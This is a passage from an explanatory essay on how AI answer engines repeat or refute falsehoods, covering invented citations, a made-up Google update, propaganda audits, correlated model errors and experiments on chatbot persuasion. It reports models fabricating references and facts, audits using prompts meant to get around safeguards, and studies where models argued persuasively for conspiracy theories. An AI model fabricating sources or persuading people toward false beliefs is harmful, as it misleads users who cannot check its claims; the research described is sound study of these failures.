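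Which theory is right affects the remedy. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more reliable reporting on neglected subjects, and that search engines warn both users and chatbots when a topic has little coverage. They also worry that talk of grooming flatters the propagandists, who exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Someone who believes the seeding theory would prefer to block the network. Blocking it would have removed all 34 links whichever theory is right, but perhaps few of the 21 false answers.

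Both studies tested chatbots from spring 2025, and companies have replaced those models several times since, so the percentages are out of date. The reasoning about empty topics should hold for longer because it depends on what is on the web.

### The search update that never happened

The claim can originate in AI-written text, without a person inventing it. In 2025, Ray, a specialist in search engine rankings, asked Perplexity for the latest news in the field. Perplexity described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", a broad change to Google's rankings that supposedly rewarded deeper expertise. Ray knew that Google had not named such updates for years, and that "Perspectives" was already the name of a Google search feature. Perplexity's two sources were AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs.

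Ray's explanation of how this happens has four steps:

1. A model writing an article about search makes up an update.
2. Other websites that publish AI-written articles automatically pick up the claim and reword it.
3. An answer engine retrieves some of these pages and cites them as sources.
4. New articles draw on the existing ones, which gives the engines more pages to find.

This is citogenesis with software doing most of the copying. Ray calls this explanation a "working theory". Ray saw the blog posts and the answers but did not trace which site had copied which. Old versions of a Wikipedia article show when somebody added a claim, but a blog's owner can change a post or its date without leaving a record the public can check.

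Marketing blogs have a reason to publish quickly, and having a model retell a story costs almost nothing. While Google was still rolling out a real update in March 2026, Ray found AI-written articles about the update's "winners and losers" that did not name a single website that had won or lost.

So far, nothing seems to have broken this loop. Ray posted about the error soon after finding it, and Perplexity's chief executive brought in his head of search. At least six months later, ChatGPT and two of Google's AI products were still describing the September update as fact. When Ray questioned a model further, it seemed to have information that the update had never taken place. If that is typical, the engine could have rejected the claim from the start but did so only when somebody expressed doubt, which most people asking about an update have no reason to do.

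The pizza story was simpler to fix because Ray owned the page and deleted it. By then, other websites and automated feeds had passed the story on, as happened with the Cwmbran roundabouts. Nobody owns all the pages about the September update, and their publishers may not know the pages are wrong.

One of OpenAI's paid models handled a similar question better. When Ray asked it about the March 2026 update, it added the names of two recognised specialists to its searches and looked for pages on their sites. This should break the loop at the third step, since the marketing blogs no longer count as sources. But this approach depends on the subject having known experts, and a newly discovered or invented disease may have none yet.

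Ray argues that answer engines treat repetition as agreement. The September update is consistent with that, since many pages repeated it. The pizza test complicates the argument, because one page was enough to get the claim into answers. In a data void, the lack of contradiction may matter more than the number of copies. Finding out would take an experiment that varies the two separately.

### Papers that nobody wrote

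Models also invent academic references. A reference has a fixed form, with authors, a year, a title and a journal, and *GhostCite* (2026) points out that a language model can easily imitate this form whether or not the paper exists. Librarians call a reference to a nonexistent paper a ghost reference.

Ben Williamson is an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh who helps to edit a journal. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he recalls that an article submitted to the journal cited him for "Education governance and datafication", a paper he had never written. When he searched for the title, he found it credited to himself and a colleague, Nelli Piattoeva, in a different journal, with a volume and page numbers. He had written with Piattoeva before, but not for that journal.

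Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this same reference. The study concludes that invented references combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. This creates a new problem for anyone counting sources, because two researchers who have never heard of each other can ask a model about the same subject and receive much the same invented reference. If both cite it, their articles seem to confirm that the paper exists. Comparing the articles' dates would not reveal the error, because both researchers got the reference from the model and neither copied the other.

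By late 2025, Google Scholar was showing 43 citations of the paper. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* how a paper that doesn't exist can have a citation count. Google Scholar extracts the reference lists from academic works, tries to match each reference to a work it already has, and counts the matches. If it can't find a match, it sometimes creates a short record from the reference alone. This is useful for old books that nobody has put online, but it can also give a ghost reference an entry with a title, authors and a growing number of citations, which careless researchers may take as proof that the paper is real.

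Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed and gave as its source a page from another journal that had cited the nonexistent paper. Depending on how Tay worded the question, the paid version sometimes found a post in which the supposed authors had disowned the paper, and then gave the right answer. This creates a loop in which a researcher cites the nonexistent paper, the citation goes online, and a chatbot offers it to the next researcher as evidence.

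The invented reference may have originated without AI. Tay found citations of the paper in articles dated 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The journals were very poor, so the dates could be wrong. But researchers have long copied references without opening the papers. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. He also doubts that models learned the invented reference from their training text, because it would be extremely rare there. They could produce it again without having memorised it if they tend to combine the same real names and keywords.

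Whatever the origin of this one, ghost references have become common. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, and found at least one ghost reference in nearly 300 of them. Most of those papers were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences. Researchers in this field study language models for a living, so ignorance of the problem can't be the whole explanation.

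Medical papers also contain invented references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit of a large public collection of medical papers, which flagged thousands of references as probably invented. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Many of the flagged references paired an invented title with a working identification number from an unrelated paper, so checking only that the link worked would not have exposed them.

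Editors, who are supposed to stop such references, also make this mistake. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports on an editorial that credited two scholars with papers they had not written. One of them, John Skrentny, had never submitted an article to the journal named in the reference. Williamson caught the fake reference at his own journal because its supposed author happened to be reading the manuscript, a coincidence few journals can count on.

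Some academic search tools have largely solved the problem by not letting the model write references. In one method Tay describes, the tool gives every document in its collection a unique code, and the model writes only the code next to each statement. An ordinary program then rejects any code that doesn't belong to a document the tool retrieved, and replaces the valid codes with full references from the database. The method needs a closed collection of real documents, so a chatbot searching the open web can't easily adopt it. Tay adds that two of the large databases behind these tools, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, don't appear to create records for references they can't match, so an invented reference has no entry in them.

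Even this method checks only that a document exists. A real paper may be nonsense, or may not support the statement that cites it. The bixonimania preprints had authors, a date and a permanent address on a genuine server, so a tool that had them in its collection would have accepted a reference to them. Somebody had to read the preprints as far as the made-up patients to catch the hoax.

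## When do answer engines repeat a falsehood and when do they refute it?

We can't tell from bixonimania and the invented search update how often answer engines repeat a falsehood, or whether people would fare better with a search engine. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, the company that had reported on the Pravda network, to put the same questions to answer engines and search engines.

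### Chatbots against search results

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* used 15 false stories, supplied by NewsGuard, that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed it was true ("why did this happen?"). For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July, the researchers put the 30 questions, in English, to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

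NPR checked whether each AI answer opened with either the right answer or a challenge to the false assumption, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically.

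In NPR's test, chatbots debunked the false story in about three quarters of their answers. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed completely, compared with 18 of 120 search results pages (15%). People asking these questions were therefore about half as likely to see the falsehood unchallenged with a chatbot as with a search engine.

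The size of the gap is less certain. All 180 answers concern the same 15 stories, and Yandex may have lowered the search engines' score. If Yandex accounted for nine of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed on 9 of 90 pages, or 10%, which is not far above the chatbots' failure rate.

The scoring is also lenient to both AI answers and results pages. Meta AI told one user that a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine *Le Point*, when it came from a video impersonating the magazine. In its sixth paragraph, the answer added that it could find no official confirmation. Answers like this were not counted in the 7%, even though many readers would stop before the sixth paragraph. A results page also passed if it had one good link among several false ones, though a reader might not click on the good one.

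The chatbots probably did better because of how they used their sources, since they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, a warning that a list of links can't add. Bad sources may still have made some answers worse, since state-aligned sites appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

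AI summaries above the search results debunked most of the stories, but they failed more often than the chatbots or the ordinary links. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk the story, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The comparison with ordinary links is a little unfair, because the 62 summaries cover a different mix of questions and engines from the 120 results pages. Readers who scroll past a summary may also find a denial in the links below it.

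Google objected that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare". The second point is a good reason not to treat 7% as the share of all chatbot answers that mislead people. It weakens the comparison with search engines less, because they got the same questions.

A bigger limitation is that the test included only falsehoods for which NewsGuard had already written a fact-check, so it provides little evidence about data voids.

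### How much depends on a fact-check?

Fact-checks might help engines refute falsehoods simply by being available to find or learn from. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* analyses 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3%, and left it unclear whether the claim was true in the other 16%. They rejected claims 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, and 76% when none had.

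Fact-checks may not explain the whole difference, because fact-checkers tend to choose widely seen claims, which also attract news coverage. But the models sometimes repeated the particular wording of corrections published before their training ended, which suggests that the models learned from those corrections. They also rejected most of the claims that hadn't been fact-checked.

A published fact-check helps only if the engine connects it with the question. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches using screenshots from misleading videos that the British charity had already fact-checked. For at least ten of the videos, Google's AI summary didn't indicate that anything was wrong.

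*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model almost always receives the right fact-check. The researchers gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek about 6,100 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Each model's score was the average of its F1 scores for the six ratings, with 1 being perfect.

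From memory alone, standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Models trained to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but Google's two search models scored lower with search. When the researchers supplied summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, the best standard model scored 0.90.

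Calling a "Pants on Fire" claim merely "False" counted as a mistake, so the low scores don't mean that the models believed most of the falsehoods. Every summary in the database ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first three results for 96% of claims, so a model could score very high by finding that summary and copying its last few words.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models reason well enough over the right information and are limited mainly by access to it. Their experiment can't separate reasoning from access, because the summaries included the verdicts. Removing them would be a fairer test of reasoning. The experiment does show that models usually follow a good fact-check once they have it, and that ordinary search often fails to supply one. PolitiFact's articles were on the open web, yet GPT-4o with search linked to the matching article in only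 46% of its answers.

### Why do other audits report much higher failure rates?

In August 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found they repeated false claims about the news in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise to web search, since the chatbots no longer declined to answer and now drew on unreliable pages.

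NewsGuard ran the same kind of audit every month, and the other months make the trend look much weaker. The June and July 2025 figures come from NewsGuard's report for June (2025) and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which each cover 11 chatbots.

| Month | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
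| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If the comparison had stopped in July, the headline could have been that false answers had barely increased in a year while debunks had risen by half. The claims changed with the news, so some months were probably harder than others. Debunks also rose in the August figures, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%, which is a substantial increase but well short of double.

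NewsGuard's 35% and NPR's 7% measure different things. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* explains that NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral prompt, a leading prompt, and one imitating a malicious user trying to get around the safeguards. NPR left out the third kind and counted an answer as a complete failure only if it did nothing to challenge the story.

Refusals also make failure rates harder to interpret. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an August 2026 audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The rates differed mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user without a correction, but it doesn't spread the claim.

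The highest failure rate comes from the broadest definition of failure. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error. Because the 7%, 35% and 90% figures use different definitions, averaging them would be meaningless, and it is more useful to compare results within each audit.

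### Are famous or new claims harder?

Famous falsehoods have many supporters as well as many debunkings. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots deal with both. From 30 October to 16 December 2024, the researchers posed as a "casually curious" user and asked Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, two versions of ChatGPT and two modes of Grok about nine conspiracy theories. They collected roughly 630 answers.

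Five of the theories had been around for at least 15 years, including the belief that aircraft secretly spray harmful chemicals ("chemtrails"). The other four concerned recent events, and the researchers wanted to know whether a shortage of fact-checks would affect the answers. Chatbots usually countered the theories about chemtrails, the 9/11 attacks and Barack Obama's birthplace with facts and reliable sources. They did so less often for claims that Donald Trump had staged the attempt on his life or rigged the 2024 election. But they handled the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton about as well as the old theories, although that claim was only weeks old.

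One possible reason is that a model can reject the claim that a hurricane was man-made from general knowledge, but needs news reports to check a claim about what happened at a particular rally. Gemini's refusals also affected the results, because it gave a stock reply with no facts or sources to 36 questions, especially political ones.

Chatbots pushed back least on theories about the oldest event, the assassination of John F. Kennedy in 1963. They often presented CIA or Mafia involvement alongside the official finding as if the two were equally well supported. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies concentrate their safeguards on racist claims and national traumas such as 9/11, and treat the Kennedy theories as harmless. They infer this from the answers, since the companies don't publish the details of their safeguards. The researchers also acknowledge that real questions about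 the assassination remain open, so a noncommittal answer is easier to defend there than on chemtrails.

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews also handled an established conspiracy theory better than a newer one. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared chemtrails with the newer idea that "15-minute cities", a plan to put shops and services near people's homes, are a plot to control residents. The summaries rarely mentioned the chemtrails theory, but 12.5% of those about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

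Age may not explain this difference either. Researchers criticised Google's chemtrails results in 2015, and the company responded by demoting the worst of them, so answer engines may handle chemtrails well because of that criticism. Also, 15-minute cities are a real policy with ordinary critics, so a summary can hardly avoid describing a debate. One example that the researchers object to mentions that critics focus on "control" and surveillance, which is misleading mainly if readers take it as support for the conspiracy theory.

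A falsehood's fame seems to help answer engines refute it when that fame has led to debunkings or prompted a company to act, but it helps less when it has mostly led to more speculation, as with Kennedy.

### Does the wording of the question matter?

In FitzGerald and colleagues' test, the chatbots countered the theory slightly more often after leading questions (78%) than after neutral ones (73%). The difference is small, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbots simply agree with whoever is asking, which would make their answers to leading questions worse.

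Wording may have more effect on which pages an engine retrieves. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put 100 claims to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat in the second half of 2025, presenting the user sometimes as a fact-checker and sometimes as a believer looking for confirmation. Low-credibility sites made up 1.8% of GPT-4o's rated sources for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer. GPT-5's share rose from 1.9% to 2.2%, and the other two hardly changed. The margins of error overlap even for the largest of these differences.

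Kasianenko and colleagues found a clearer effect from single words. A search for "15 minute city segregation" produced a notably different summary from one for "15-minute cities". Google told them that AI Overviews try to match web content "to the words in your query". That could explain why using a believer's vocabulary is riskier than asking a believer's question. "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" states the claim openly, so a model can detect and refute it. The word "segregation" makes no claim, but it may lead the search towards pages by people who use it that way.

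Believers and scientists use some of the same words. For a related conference paper, *Searching for the Truth*, Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues (2025) built searches from forum posts about "geoengineering". Scientists use this term for real research into altering the climate, and believers in chemtrails cite that research as proof of a plot.

A follow-up prompt can also help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that he usually gets a better answer when he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. Ray had a similar experience with the invented Google update.

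### Language and the supply of reliable pages

In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (July 2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. When asked neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Mistral's chatbot, asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, said there was no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

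The subject mattered more than the language. Chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Even in English, they repeated 33% of the Taiwan claims. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media give little coverage to Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. This fits the prediction that falsehoods spread best where reliable information is scarce, though the comparison rests on only five claims about each subject.

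Language didn't affect every product in the same way. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot did worse in English than in Mandarin. An earlier audit in seven languages, *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but it counted refusals as failures, so those rates are a weaker measure of how often chatbots repeated a claim.

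State media can reach an answer through retrieval or training. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles. AI systems that retrieved pages from it gave less factual answers and were less consistent across languages, especially when the pages came from outlets aimed at foreign audiences. Lin and Blachez cite a *Nature* study of a widely used training dataset, in which almost a quarter of the material about China's political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with the wording of state-coordinated media.

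### Is any product reliably better?

Differences between products are often larger than the effects of wording or language, but the rankings change from one test to the next. Perplexity is the clearest case. FitzGerald and colleagues rated it the strongest of their seven chatbots in late 2024. It debunked every claim in NewsGuard's August 2024 audit, but a year later it repeated 47%, according to The Decoder. Around the same time, Vykopal and colleagues found that it used the most credible sources of the four products they tested, with 86% of its rated sources judged credible, compared with 71% for GPT-5.

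Perplexity may have changed between tests. The tests also measured different things, since Vykopal and colleagues didn't score whether an answer reached the right verdict. An answer can cite good newspapers and still get the claim wrong, or cite a propaganda site to refute it. NewsGuard's scores for each chatbot are also uncertain because they seem to rest on few answers. The percentages are consistent with 30 answers per chatbot, the number NewsGuard used in June. In that case, Claude's 10% would be three false answers and Gemini's 17% would be five.

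The number of sources matters too, because each extra page is another chance to include a bad one. GPT-5 averaged 20 sources per conversation and cited a disinformation site in 15% of conversations, while Perplexity averaged six and cited one in 3.5%. Qwen Chat rarely cited low-credibility sites, but when it did, they supported about 60% of the factual statements in the answer.

GPT-5 automatically switched to a "thinking" mode in only 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 86% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 70% in the rest. The switch wasn't random, so those conversations may have been about subjects with better sources. If the effect is real, it could fit with the tiny gain from reasoning that DeVerna and colleagues measured, because thinking can't supply a fact that the model lacks but may help it choose between pages.

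### What about urban legends?

None of these audits tested classic urban legends or common misconceptions as a category. They used political claims, propaganda and conspiracy theories, mostly because those seem more dangerous. PolitiFact's archive contains a few claims that resemble legends, such as a Facebook story that all McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, but a score averaged over thousands of claims doesn't measure how answer engines handle those few.

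The existing results give reasons to expect that chatbots could either refute famous urban legends or repeat them. Fact-checkers such as Snopes have been debunking these legends for decades, which should make them easy to refute. But a company has little reason to train a chatbot to dispute the Vanishing Hitchhiker legend, and the Kennedy answers suggest that chatbots may be less likely to challenge stories that seem harmless. People may also ask to hear a legend without asking whether it is true, and none of the scoring methods would count a well-told ghost story as a failure.

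NPR's method would need few changes to work for legends. Researchers could choose famous and obscure legends, some with a published debunking and some without, and ask chatbots and search engines neutral and leading questions about them. They would also need to include some true stories that sound like legends, because otherwise a chatbot that calls every strange story false would get a perfect score.

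## What changes when people hear a story from an AI instead of from one another?

People have mostly heard urban legends from someone they knew, often with others listening. Dégh and Vázsonyi described such a telling as partly a debate, and a listener who thinks the story is nonsense can say so in front of everyone. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legend can also object to the reply, but they usually read it alone, without a friend who knows better there to correct it.

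The replies also differ less from place to place than legends do. Tellers of the Vanishing Hitchhiker moved the ghost to a local crossroads, but most of the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested gave nearly the same answers in Manchester as in Bern. An engine's answer can still change within minutes, but the changes don't build up as they do in a legend, because the engine doesn't start from the answer it gave the previous user.

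Newspapers also give many people the same words, but their readers can all see the same mistake, and one of them may write to the editor. If a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same wrong answer in separate conversations, none of them knows that the other 999 got it.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A cautious person might put the question to a second chatbot. This works best if the two tend to be wrong about different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a test question when both were wrong. With four options, models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. One model from Google and another from the company Writer matched on more than 99% of these questions, although no public information connects the two. That pair is extreme, but models in general agreed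 substantially when both were wrong, and the more accurate ones agreed more. (Faulty test questions may explain part of this, since good models will "fail" together wherever the official answer is wrong.)

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models, taking two at a time and asking both whether the same claims were true. If each model wrongly accepts a share $p$ of false claims, the share that both accept is

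$$p^2 + \rho \, p(1-p)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Suppose each model accepts 20 out of 100 false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4 claims on average. With a correlation of 0.25, the average for the models' written answers, both would accept 8. The second model would then reject 12 of the 20 false claims the first accepted, but it would miss twice as many as an independent model would.

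Choosing a second model from a different family, such as one from another developer, hardly helped. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. They cite an estimate by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

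These models judged fixed claims without searching the web. Answer engines might make the same mistakes less often, because they often retrieve different pages, but in a data void, where a search finds few relevant pages, they may all find the same bad page.

Shared mistakes change how a falsehood spreads, even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people hear a legend from 1,000 different tellers, each with an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong. About 100 people will hear a false version. Now suppose all 1,000 ask one engine, which has a 10% chance of being wrong about any given legend and gives everyone the same answer. The average is still 100 people per legend, but now everyone hears a false version of one legend in ten and nobody hears a false version of the rest. Real cases fall in between, since human tellers copy one another and an engine's answers can vary.

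When people all get a story from the same AI engine, they can't correct it in the way Anderson described, by comparing several tellers. Three friends who asked that engine will agree whether or not it was right. They also lose the useful clue that local variants provided. Someone who hears that the Vanishing Hitchhiker died outside Baltimore, and then that she died on a road near home, has a reason to doubt both stories. One advantage of an engine is that a company that finds an error in it can try to fix it for everyone, which nobody could do for the hitchhiker legend.

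### Do people act on stories that an AI made up?

Folklorists call acting out a legend "ostension". Tolbert and Gramigna (2024), in *Res Ipsa*, credit Dégh and Vázsonyi with bringing the idea into folklore studies. One of Dégh and Vázsonyi's examples was the legend that strangers hand out poisoned sweets at Halloween. They suggested that in the few documented poisonings, the killer knew the legend and acted it out, which gave people a real case to cite when they retold it.

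A milder form is legend-tripping, or visiting a place because of the story attached to it. Dégh and Vázsonyi distinguished several things that can happen at a supposedly haunted site where no ghost appears. A prankster may pretend to be the ghost, a visitor may mistake something else for it, or somebody may lie about having seen it, and each of these helps the legend.

The nearest equivalent with AI is people travelling to attractions that don't exist. In July 2025 the website of Tasmania Tours, an Australian tour operator, listed Weldborough Hot Springs among the seven best hot springs experiences in Tasmania. Weldborough has a cold river but no hot springs. Saueurs (2026) reports in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that visitors kept arriving, including a group of 24 drivers who had made a detour. Marcus, in *Tourists traveled to Australia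 for its famous hot springs*, puts the number in the hundreds.

This only partly resembles legend-tripping. Legend-trippers know that they are visiting the scene of a story, and the doubt is part of the fun. The Weldborough visitors thought they were reading a travel guide and wanted to bathe in a hot spring. An afternoon there was enough to disprove the claim, which a night at a haunted bridge can't do for a ghost. The false claim survived anyway, because the disappointed visitors had no effect on the page that later visitors read.

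An answer engine also wasn't needed to mislead anyone here. According to the tour company's owner, an outside marketing firm had used AI to produce the content, and some posts went online by mistake while he was abroad. So a model invented the springs, but people published them. News reports often lump such cases together with errors that a chatbot makes in reply to a question:

- **Errors in a chatbot's answer.** Two tourists in Peru set out for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which doesn't exist, with a description that Great Walks attributes to an AI system. In Japan, ChatGPT told Dana Yao that the last ropeway down from Mount Misen left at 17:30, but it had already closed, as ZME Science recounts. Mount Misen and its ropeway are real, so only the time was wrong.
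- **False material that people published.** A couple travelled to a cable car in Malaysia that existed only in an AI-generated TikTok video. In Houston, Gray (2026), in *AI-generated event flyers are catfishing Houstonians*, warned that flyers on social media may advertise events that aren't happening.

AI probably played little part in the best-known case. On 31 October 2024 thousands of people gathered in central Dublin for a Halloween parade that nobody had organised, until the police asked them to leave. The website that listed the parade did use AI, but its owner said AI did only "10 per cent or 20 per cent" of the work and blamed a writer's mistake, according to The Irish Post (2024). Dawn's *Pakistani firm apologises after advertising 'Halloween parade'* (2024) explains that a member of staff had copied the listing for the previous year's real parade. The owner had reason to play down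 the AI's part, but the copied listing is enough to explain the error. The listing then spread on social media without a chatbot's help.

In September 2026 more than ten buses of tourists arrived in the Romanian village of Jurilovca for a fish-soup festival that wasn't taking place. Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026) reports that travel agencies had been advertising the festival since early summer without asking the local council that organises it. The advertised dates ranged from late August to mid-September, which might have made a careful customer suspicious. Several tourists told the mayor that ChatGPT had confirmed the festival, and when he checked, it gave him the same false information. PCWPlus' *Rengeteg turista jelent meg egy, a ChatGPT által meghirdetett halfesztiválon* blames ChatGPT in its headline, but the agencies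 seem to have made the claim first.

When the council tried to stop the trips, some agencies cited the internet and AI as proof that the festival was on. According to Népszava, ChatGPT probably got its information from the agencies' advertisements, in which case the agencies were citing their own mistake.

All these cases reached the news because somebody travelled. Nobody has counted the people who checked and stayed at home, or compared the number of wasted trips with the number that outdated guidebooks used to cause. The cases show that people act on false AI-written text, but not that they act on it more often than on other false text. None involves anyone acting out a legend with a plot, as the Halloween poisoners may have done.

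### Can a chatbot talk people out of a false belief?

The best evidence on belief comes from experiments with conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had an AI model argue against it in a written conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later. The result was surprising because corrections usually have modest effects on such beliefs, and many researchers thought committed believers would ignore evidence.

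Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two more experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why it worked (*Just the Facts*, 2026). In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Belief fell by a similar amount when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. But it fell by only 3.8 points when they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. The groups were too small to reveal modest differences between the other versions.

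The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and added a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and 1.4 points in the control group. A single written message lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation. This is encouraging for answer engines, which often give one reply. But the message addressed each person's own reasons for believing, which a general summary above search results can't do.

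People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, although those with little trust still moved by about 11 points. Among people whose friends and family mostly shared their belief, belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. But they gave the second rating straight after the conversation, before they could discuss it with those friends.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people could be as persuasive as the AI if they had the same evidence. That seems plausible because the effect depended so much on facts, but neither experiment included a human debunker. If they are right, the AI's main advantage over a sceptical friend is that it can answer nearly any claim in detail.

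Facts are harder to supply just after an event, when rumours spread most easily. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations with a language model in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs more than an unrelated chat or a fixed fact sheet did. Some analyses, but not others, found that people also believed less in other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

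### Can it talk them into one?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, for the models that mostly followed both instructions.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
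|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the truth had no clear advantage unless the researchers told the model to argue truthfully. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Companies have since released newer models, so these rankings are out of date, but the range of results shows that the effect on belief depends a lot on how a company builds its product.

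People seem to respond to whatever looks like evidence, because they can't check it during a conversation. Removing false statements doesn't fully solve this. Arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims. Facts can mislead when a writer selects them to suggest a false conclusion, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately might find little wrong.

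After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first study, belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, few people who get a wrong answer will be corrected so thoroughly and so quickly.

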